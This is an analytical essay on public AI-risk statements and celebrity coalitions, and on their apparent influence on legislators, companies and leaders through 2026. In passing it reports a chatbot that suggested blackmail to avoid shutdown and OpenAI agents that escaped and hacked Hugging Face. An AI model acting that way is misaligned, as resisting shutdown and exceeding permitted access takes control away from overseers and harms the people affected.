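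Political allies can also change minds when they say something unexpected. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) showed Americans corrections of false claims about climate change and varied who made them. Republican politicians who affirmed the science were more persuasive than Democrats or scientists without a party label. A Republican gains little politically from saying this, so people have less reason to suspect a motive. Similarly, Chiang and Knight (2011), whose work Garthwaite and Moore discuss, found that newspaper endorsements affected readers' votes only when readers didn't expect them from that paper.

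The closest thing to a field test of a cross-party AI coalition is a climate advertising campaign. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a month of online advertisements aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a former Republican congressman, a retired Air Force general and a climate scientist who is an evangelical Christian. Republicans who lived where the advertisements ran became several points more likely to accept that climate change is real, caused by people and harmful. This is stronger evidence than a survey experiment, because people saw the advertisements in daily life and the researchers had a comparison group.

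It suggests that Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore could influence conservatives if they kept talking about AI to their own audiences. A signature gives people much less exposure to the message than a month of advertisements. The mix of names seems to have helped the Superintelligence Statement reach conservatives, since Turning Point USA reported it to its readers. But Beck and Steve Bannon surprised their regular listeners less than other people by signing, because both had been criticising AI for some time.

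An endorser can also drive people away. Garthwaite and Moore describe a field experiment by Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009) in which voters in Pennsylvania heard that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for the candidates, apparently because the group's support made them suspicious.

A list that includes both Bannon and Susan Rice therefore gives nearly everybody one name to trust and one to dislike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bannon's name raises support for a statement by 10 points among the quarter of the public who trust him and lowers it by 6 points among the half who dislike him. Overall support then falls by half a point (2.5 minus 3). If Rice's name reassures the people who dislike him enough that their support falls by only 2 points, overall support rises by 1.5 points. The organisers are counting on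 the second outcome. No published experiment has tested this by showing some people only Bannon's name, some only Rice's and some both.

The organisers can also reduce the problem by showing different names to different people. A conservative radio host will probably mention Bannon and leave out Rice without being asked.

### Fame and knowledge

The most common complaint about celebrity campaigning is that being famous doesn't make someone knowledgeable. An actor can't judge whether researchers will be able to control a superintelligence, and the actor's admirers may mistake fame for knowledge.

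When the Superintelligence Statement came out, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said, in a comment that Dupré quoted, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Bengio, himself an expert, also said that the public should have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". On this view, superintelligence would affect everybody, so experts should not decide alone whether to build it.

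Both sides are right about different questions. Whether a system is likely to escape human control is a technical question, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt's opinion adds nothing to Hinton's. But he has as much right as Hinton to say how much risk people should accept in return for new medicines or greater wealth, because that is a question of values. The Statement's two conditions follow this division, since scientists are supposed to judge safety and the public is supposed to consent.

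But the argument justifies listening to the public, not to celebrities in particular. Film stars and royalty aren't typical of the public, so the institute's poll of ordinary adults is much better evidence of what the public wants than the signatures of 800 prominent people. The celebrities are useful because they get people to notice the poll.

Dupré herself criticised the Statement for treating superintelligence as an achievable goal, which some experts doubted, and for omitting the harm AI already does, such as misinformation, faked pornography and mental health crises. She also wrote that the Pause letter "pretty much did nothing". Engadget was more sceptical and described AI as useful only for a narrow range of tasks. That description was doubtful in October 2025 and is wrong now that AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics. Supporters could reply that a single sentence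 can't cover every harm and that several signatories also campaign against present ones. The much longer Pro-Human AI Declaration includes many of these present harms.

### Simplified messages

The sociologists David Meyer and Joshua Gamson warned in 1995 that celebrities tend to pull a movement towards uncontroversial claims, because they depend on being popular. Dean Ball makes a similar complaint when he says the Superintelligence Statement hides the unpleasant details of a ban. The Statement is hardly bland, though, since it calls on governments to prohibit the declared goal of some of the world's richest companies. The scientists on the list also wanted to sign a text without details.

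Team Human's website is a clearer example of how a campaign for a mass audience can lose accuracy. It says that companies are racing to build AI "with no oversight", although the European Union regulates the largest models. It also says that "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" support the conditions in the Superintelligence Statement. Someone reading quickly might think that hundreds of Nobel laureates had signed, but the launch list had five. Such faults are common in advertising, but a critic in Congress could use them to dismiss the whole campaign.

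Creators also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI safety, told other creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but results like this give creators a strong incentive to look for the most frightening detail.

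Supporters can fairly answer that most people will never read a research paper, and that a simplified video is better than none. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work at Anthropic, told the creators in Berkeley that the technical vocabulary of AI safety means nothing to the public. He gets strangers' attention by saying, "I think we might all die." He is at least being honest about what he believes, but messages like this become a problem when the people delivering them believe something milder.

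### Who holds celebrities to account

Nobody elects celebrities, so it seems unfair for them to have more influence over policy than other people. The political scientist John Street has defended them by arguing that performers can represent people who feel that politicians don't represent them. Supporters can add that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either. That is a good reply to anyone who would leave AI policy to the companies, but it doesn't show that celebrities represent the public well.

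Online creators do answer to their viewers in one respect. In summer 2026, Hank Green's fans noticed that he had said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video. They thought it sounded like a chatbot and accused him of reading an AI-written script. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that he had used ChatGPT for research but had said the phrase spontaneously. He still apologised and said he was "mortified" to have let people down. His viewers could punish him within days, faster than voters can punish a politician, but they were judging his honesty and his use of AI, not the quality of his advice on regulation.

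The episode also shows organisers that a campaign relying on a creator's reputation suffers when that reputation is damaged, and that anyone who campaigns against the AI industry's plans while using its products can expect trouble.

Green is also an awkward messenger because he doubts that AI will kill us. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about his sponsored video, he said he took several points of view on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking the idea "silly". He was open about this, and he had interviewed critics of AI hype as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A viewer who took the video as a sign that Green feared extinction would still have been mistaken. An unpaid signature is better evidence of what a creator believes, even if it reaches fewer people.

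### Backlash and respectability

Campaigns by prominent people can also make opponents more resistant. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology. Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the rival camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, while civil rights got too little attention.

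Hickok's organisation nevertheless endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so she evidently doesn't think every broad coalition does harm. White House officials were hostile before Prince Harry and the other celebrities became involved, so the celebrities didn't cause that hostility. The risk of a backlash is greater among voters who have no opinion yet and might come to see AI safety as a cause for rich Californians.

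Another objection to broad coalitions is that they lend respectability to their most controversial members. Many people regard Bannon as a danger to democracy, and listing him beside Nobel laureates presents him as a reasonable participant in a serious debate. Some people may have chosen not to sign for this reason, though no count of them exists.

Bertrand Russell faced the same choice with the Manifesto of 1955, and he included communists because a warning signed only by Western liberals would have been easy to dismiss. Signing the same statement as somebody does not mean approving of anything else they have done. Bannon already has a large audience, and the scientists probably gained more from access to his listeners than he gained in respectability from them. That exchange is reasonable if superintelligence might kill everybody, but it looks worse to somebody who thinks that danger is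 remote and Bannon's politics are a danger today.

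## How statements influence governments and companies

A public risk statement has no legal force, so it can change a decision only by influencing the people who make it. Officials sometimes quote a statement when announcing a policy, which makes its influence visible. Committees may also invite signatories to testify or advise. In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei on how to regulate AI, eight weeks after all three had signed the extinction statement. But Bengio had won a Turing Award, Russell had written a standard textbook and Amodei led a major AI company, so the senators had reason to invite them whether or not they had signed anything.

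A statement signed by respected people can also protect politicians from ridicule. A senator who warns about losing control of AI sounds less eccentric when Nobel laureates have signed a similar warning. This effect is hard to detect because the senator may feel braver without ever mentioning the statement.

Inside companies, a statement can show worried employees how many colleagues agree with them. Suppose that 60 of a laboratory's 100 researchers want to slow down, but none will tell management unless they think at least 20 others agree. If everybody guesses that only 10 do, all 60 keep quiet. A letter signed by 30 of them would show that the guess was too low, and the other 30 might then speak up too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have had a similar effect in mind when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that it "helps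 establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate.

### Testing a claim of influence

A statement does not necessarily cause the decisions that follow it, though organisers like to take credit for them. Four questions help to check such a claim. Did the decision come after the statement and give the signatories what they wanted? Did the decision-maker cite the statement? What else could explain the decision? Would it have been made without the statement?

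Citations are the easiest evidence of a statement's influence to find, but they can mislead, because speechwriters often look for a good quotation after a leader has decided what to do. A statement can also influence politicians who never cite it, since they may prefer to present an idea as their own.

The most important question in judging a statement's influence is whether the decision would have happened anyway, and nobody can be certain of the answer. Suppose a government had a 60 per cent chance of holding an AI summit without a statement and a 75 per cent chance with one. If the statement could never prevent a summit, it made the difference in 15 of every 75 cases where one took place, or one in five. The statement's organiser would probably be wrong to claim to have caused the summit. But a one-in-five chance of having caused an important decision could still be worth the effort, because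 a statement takes much less work than years of lobbying.

### Paul Berg's letter on gene splicing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to form an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

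The NIH formed its committee that October, and about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the NIH issued its own guidelines in 1976. No laboratory is known to have broken the halt.

The letter is a very clear case of influence, because the results closely matched its requests and followed within months. Some scientists were already cautious. Berg had postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues objected, and scientists at a 1973 conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Individual researchers might therefore have been careful without the letter, but it seems unlikely that competing laboratories in several countries would all have stopped at once.

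The letter worked largely because its signatories and readers were the scientists who did the research it covered. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the technique, and anyone who agreed with the letter could comply by not doing an experiment. Most of the laboratories depended on public money, and no company yet had a product to protect. The halt was also narrow and likely to end with the proposed meeting.

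Most signatories of the Pause letter, by contrast, wanted other people to stop. The employees who signed the Pacing letter are more like Berg and his colleagues, because they build the systems they worry about. But they asked a government for help and did not promise to postpone any of their own work.

### Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear tests

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. The signers wanted an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, partly because radioactive fallout would harm children not yet born. The number of signers later passed 11,000.

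The three nuclear powers stopped testing late that year, until the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, and the chairman of the Nobel Committee doubted that governments would have reached the treaty by 1963 without Pauling's persistence.

The treaty came five years after the petition, and there are many other explanations for it. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and by the late 1950s researchers were finding radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to look for an agreement.

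The most direct official responses to Pauling were hostile. When he circulated an American version of his petition in 1957, President Eisenhower said that some of the scientists were outside their own field and that the protest looked organised. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped Pauling collect signatures, and he refused.

The petition probably helped keep fallout in the news. The treaty's terms are consistent with public worry about fallout, since governments gave up the tests that spread it and kept testing underground. However, governments also disagreed about how to detect underground explosions, and that disagreement would have produced the same compromise. Pauling may have hastened the treaty a little, but the evidence is far weaker than it is for Berg.

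### The Pause letter and the European Parliament

No company is known to have paused because of the Pause letter. Its clearest political result came on 17 April 2023, about three weeks after the launch, when twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a letter in reply. They shared some of the signatories' concerns but found parts of the text alarmist. They promised to write rules for very powerful general-purpose AI into the Act and urged Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit.

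The reply shows that the letter reached the right people within weeks, but not that it changed the law. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments had agreed by December 2022 that it should cover general-purpose systems. ChatGPT then made such systems widely known. In June 2023 the Parliament backed duties for their makers. It would probably have done so without the letter, though the letter may have helped members who wanted stricter rules win an existing argument.

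Politicians can also use a published text long after its launch. Bernie Sanders, for example, quoted the letter in his draft bill on data centres three years later.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

The extinction statement has the best record of official citations. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said within about a day that his government was looking at it very carefully. In June António Guterres said the loudest alarms were coming from AI's own developers, and that the world should take their comparison with nuclear war seriously. Von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in late October, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

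Sunak would probably have held some kind of summit without the one-sentence statement, although he announced the summit only about a week after the statement came out. He wanted Britain to play a leading part in AI, and his government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI in April. On 24 May, six days before the statement was published, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats.

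The statement may have had more influence on the summit's topic. Many critics wanted governments to concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, but Sunak focused the summit on the most advanced models and the risk of catastrophe. The three company heads he met in May had privately argued for attention to those risks before they signed the statement. An outsider can't tell whether their private arguments or the public statement influenced him more.

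Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration together with the EU. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it doesn't mention extinction or require anyone to limit those models. The governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio in charge. His signature was probably not why they chose him, but it evidently hadn't ruined his credibility with them.

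### Hollywood and California's SB 1047

In September 2024 two groups of signatories tried to influence Governor Gavin Newsom's decision on SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature had passed. Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

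On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Some worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed the bill, so they probably risked more by signing than most signatories did. Two weeks later, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including J. J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, also asked him to sign the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

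When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, he argued that it might give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones in risky uses. He also faced considerable pressure from the bill's opponents, who included AI companies and several Californian Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Her opinion probably mattered more to him than those of the bill's celebrity supporters.

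Entertainers had more success that month with laws about their own work. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws that restrict digital copies of performers, which the actors' union strongly supported. This fits the research finding that celebrities are most persuasive on subjects that suit them, but AI companies also opposed these laws much less strongly.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The letters may have made it harder for him to do nothing, although Wiener's persistence is a simpler explanation. A year later Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described this as part of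 a rush among possible presidential candidates to show that they took AI seriously.

### The Superintelligence Statement and Congress

Eleven months after the Superintelligence Statement, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence. That is the closest any American legislators have come to the signatories' demand. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to support an outright ban.

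Sanders gave other reasons for the plan, however. When he announced it on 3 September, he referred to the Hugging Face incident and argued that the companies' leaders had acknowledged losing control of their technology. His essay from that day, *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), begins with messages that the escaped OpenAI agents had sent each other, such as "Sacrifice final now." Cappelletti, who saw the bill before its release, did not mention the Superintelligence Statement.

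Several company employees had a more direct part in the bill, endorsing it by name. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These endorsements go much further than the Pacing letter, which does not call for a ban.

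There is some evidence of personal contact between the Statement's signatories and legislators. In the week before he introduced the bill, Sanders attended an AI conference with Steve Bannon, who had signed the Statement. On 15 September Representative Don Beyer spoke at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, and a letter to House leaders that he led has the same date. Such meetings may influence legislators more than a list of names, but nobody has shown that they led to the bill.

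The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. If any other bill, hearing or resolution cites the Superintelligence Statement, it has attracted little attention. The Statement may still have given Sanders political cover by making a ban sound less extreme before he proposed one, but that kind of influence would leave almost no evidence.

### The Pacing letter

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* believe that AI systems may soon do the research that produces better AI, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They think competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that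 they are not calling for a slowdown now.

The letter had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July 2026 and 1,386 by September. They included Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, appear to have signed after the first few days. Sutskever warned in his comment that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

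The companies reacted differently. According to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI agreed that it might become necessary to pace AI and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed, and Google did not immediately reply. Sam Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

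Altman made his remark on the day the letter launched, so it can't be a result of the letter's success. He linked the remark to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. The organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before the disclosure, since 1,134 employees are hard to recruit in a week, but the incident gave them a recent, well-known example.

In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra. The company gave cybersecurity as the reason, so the decision is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after a delay of only a few weeks to one model, whereas the letter sought international tools for pacing the whole industry.

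On 10 August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand a pause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, reported that he quoted the companies' own safety pledges against them. Ya Libnan's *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described these as earlier promises to stop or pause if a system became too risky to control. A company that endorses a warning gives politicians another statement to use in this way, though its leaders may not have intended that.

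### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its competitors did.

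The other leaders responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

The connection with the Pacing letter is documented but slight. Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to the letter, but he said he had been convinced by two other things. These were AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident, which he said had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.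 He was also one of the letter's first signatories, so it probably reflected an opinion he already held.

A resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's September essay. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz thought the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, before the Pacing letter came out, that politics moves far too slowly for AI, so he might well have written the essay without the letter.

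The letter could still have made him less afraid of being the only one to call for a slowdown, because it showed him that hundreds of people at rival companies shared the concern. He had no reason to mention this effect, so it remains a plausible guess for which nobody has published evidence.

Amodei dismissed the Pause letter, writing that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He didn't present his essay as a late success for the letter's signatories. They could reply that outside inspection would have been easier to set up before the race became so expensive.

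So far the companies have promised more inspection rather than slower progress. Evaluators could tell the public if a company broke a promise to slow down, but they don't slow the company down themselves. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the September essay was an argument for concentrating power in Anthropic, a common suspicion when companies warn about their own products.

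### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress made several proposals on AI that September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test AI systems. Ten House members from both parties, led by Beyer, asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Other members promoted a compulsory "kill switch" and a broader bill called the Frontier Act.

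The legislators mostly cited incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House members called the incidents "warning shots" and complained that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face. FedScoop's account of their appeal, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), did not mention the Pacing letter.

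AI company employees had some influence, but apparently more as individuals than as signatories. Solender wrote that the new efforts appeared in the week after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. That was six weeks after more than a thousand of their colleagues signed a joint letter. A story about a named person resigning over a grievance is easier to follow than one about a request for governance tools.

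The order of events also suggests that the incidents mattered more than the statements. The Superintelligence Statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration both came out well before July 2026, and neither caused such a rush. The rush came after OpenAI's disclosure and the detailed investigation in August. But the Pacing letter came out between the disclosure and the investigation, so its effect cannot be fully separated from theirs. Without years of warnings, legislators might also have treated an escaped AI agent as an ordinary hacking story.

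The proposals did not advance before the midterm elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had warned against smothering American innovation, instead cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early.

President Trump replied to the industry's leaders rather than to any list of signatories. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". His timing and choice of target make it very likely that Amodei, Altman and Musk provoked him. If so, their support for a slowdown had an immediate effect on the White House, but the opposite of the one they wanted.

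Trump's tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States stayed well ahead of China, but later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". No public evidence connects the task force to the Pacing letter. Trump had other reasons to act, including the incidents, an approaching election and public concern about AI. He also had talks with Xi Jinping in late September, and the Associated Press had expected AI safety to be a central subject.

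### The lawsuit over the slowdown

The executives' statements also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The link is certain in this case because the subscribers sued over the public support itself.

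American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then get less for their money. A joint promise to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement, even if the companies made it for safety. The law gives competitors much more freedom to jointly ask the government for new rules. The signatories of the Pacing letter did that, so they probably face less legal risk than chief executives who publicly agree with each other about how fast to go.

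Amodei had already written in his essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought safety work could proceed without one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

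The subscribers may well lose, since similar public statements by several people are weak evidence of a secret deal. But the lawsuit already gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives not to endorse the next call for a slowdown, or to support only requests to governments.

### The November calls from the UN and Britain

On 23 November Guterres called on governments to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and the disclosure of risks.

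Both leaders wanted things that signatories had wanted earlier. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had also demanded an international agreement by a fixed date, and the Pacing letter was about AI that does AI research. But neither leader is known to have said that a statement persuaded him, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and the similarity of the ideas.

There is a stronger case that the statements had some influence on Guterres, because he publicly relied on AI developers' warnings in June 2023. But he was already asking for international action then, long before the events of 2026, so he would probably have made another appeal anyway. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 23 September technology executives had urged the UN to act. A direct request from the companies he hoped to regulate may have encouraged him more than another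 signed statement.

Burnham had several domestic reasons to give the speech. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill, and the mathematicians had asked the Royal Society to take their warning to the government. Throughout the summer, companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so the speech let him respond to this pressure without yet regulating anyone.

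## Possible side effects: distraction, hype and lost credibility

Critics fear that public warnings of extinction from AI might draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or advertise the products of the companies whose leaders sign them. They also fear that scientists who campaign might lose the public's trust, and that rival statements might make experts look more divided than they are. Researchers have tested parts of each claim, but most of the best experiments on trust concern climate change and elections.

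### Distraction from present harms

The distraction argument assumes that AI already harms people and that the public, reporters and politicians have limited attention, which few people dispute. It also makes the disputed assumption that attention to extinction risk takes attention away from these present harms rather than from something unrelated to AI.

The Pause letter provoked a well-known version of the argument within days. It had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, and four of the paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the signatories were worrying about imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the internet with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's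 proposals, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for what their products do.

Gebru and colleagues also worried that people who talk about an AI system as a mind with its own intentions may hold it responsible for harm instead of the company that built it. This is a real danger in some writing about AI, but the signatories of the Pause letter asked companies to stop and governments to make them liable. Gebru and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms.

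Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed comparison in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They paired each of three dangers in the Pause letter with a version that was already hurting people. The signatories feared a flood of propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried about people who trust a chatbot's mistakes. The technology site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the fear that all jobs would be lost, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. The signatories also feared a loss of control over civilisation, while Kapoor and Narayanan worried about hackers who could trick an AI assistant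 into leaking data or shutting down systems.

Security and loss of control have proved hard to separate. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 was both a security failure, which Kapoor and Narayanan had rightly worried about, and a loss of control, which they had called a "sci-fi" worry.

*Nature* joined the critics in June 2023, after the extinction statement, with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors as calling such narratives "fearmongering" and comparing the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the Pause letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains that such distraction could happen because people take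 cues from each other about what deserves attention, so one subject can crowd out the rest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the philosopher David Thorstad's more cynical version of the distraction argument, in which companies and politicians talk about distant dangers to escape pressure over present ones.

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He used aviation as a rough guide. Airlines have about three serious accidents a year in some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in ten million flights, and he thought people should accept no higher risk from a technology that might kill everybody. The comparison is crude, because the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent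 covers the whole future of AI rather than a single flight, but that estimate is half a million times higher.

Price is right that *Nature*'s editors needed a much stronger case to dismiss the danger. But his principle does not refute the distraction argument, because a danger that deserves attention can still draw it away from other problems. Brauner and Chan replied more directly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people should discuss both kinds of harm and that tackling present problems could help prevent extinction.

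Whether warnings about extinction crowd out discussion of present harms depends partly on whether they increase the total attention to AI. Suppose a legislature spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If it moves three of those days to extinction risk, seven are left for present harms. If the warnings also persuade legislators to spend 15 days on AI, they can spend three on extinction risk and 12 on present harms.

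### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

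The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms. If anything, those ratings rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase could be due to chance. In the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

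One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction gave a lower rating to how much immediate harms would matter if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small and could be chance. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence a little. Emma Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

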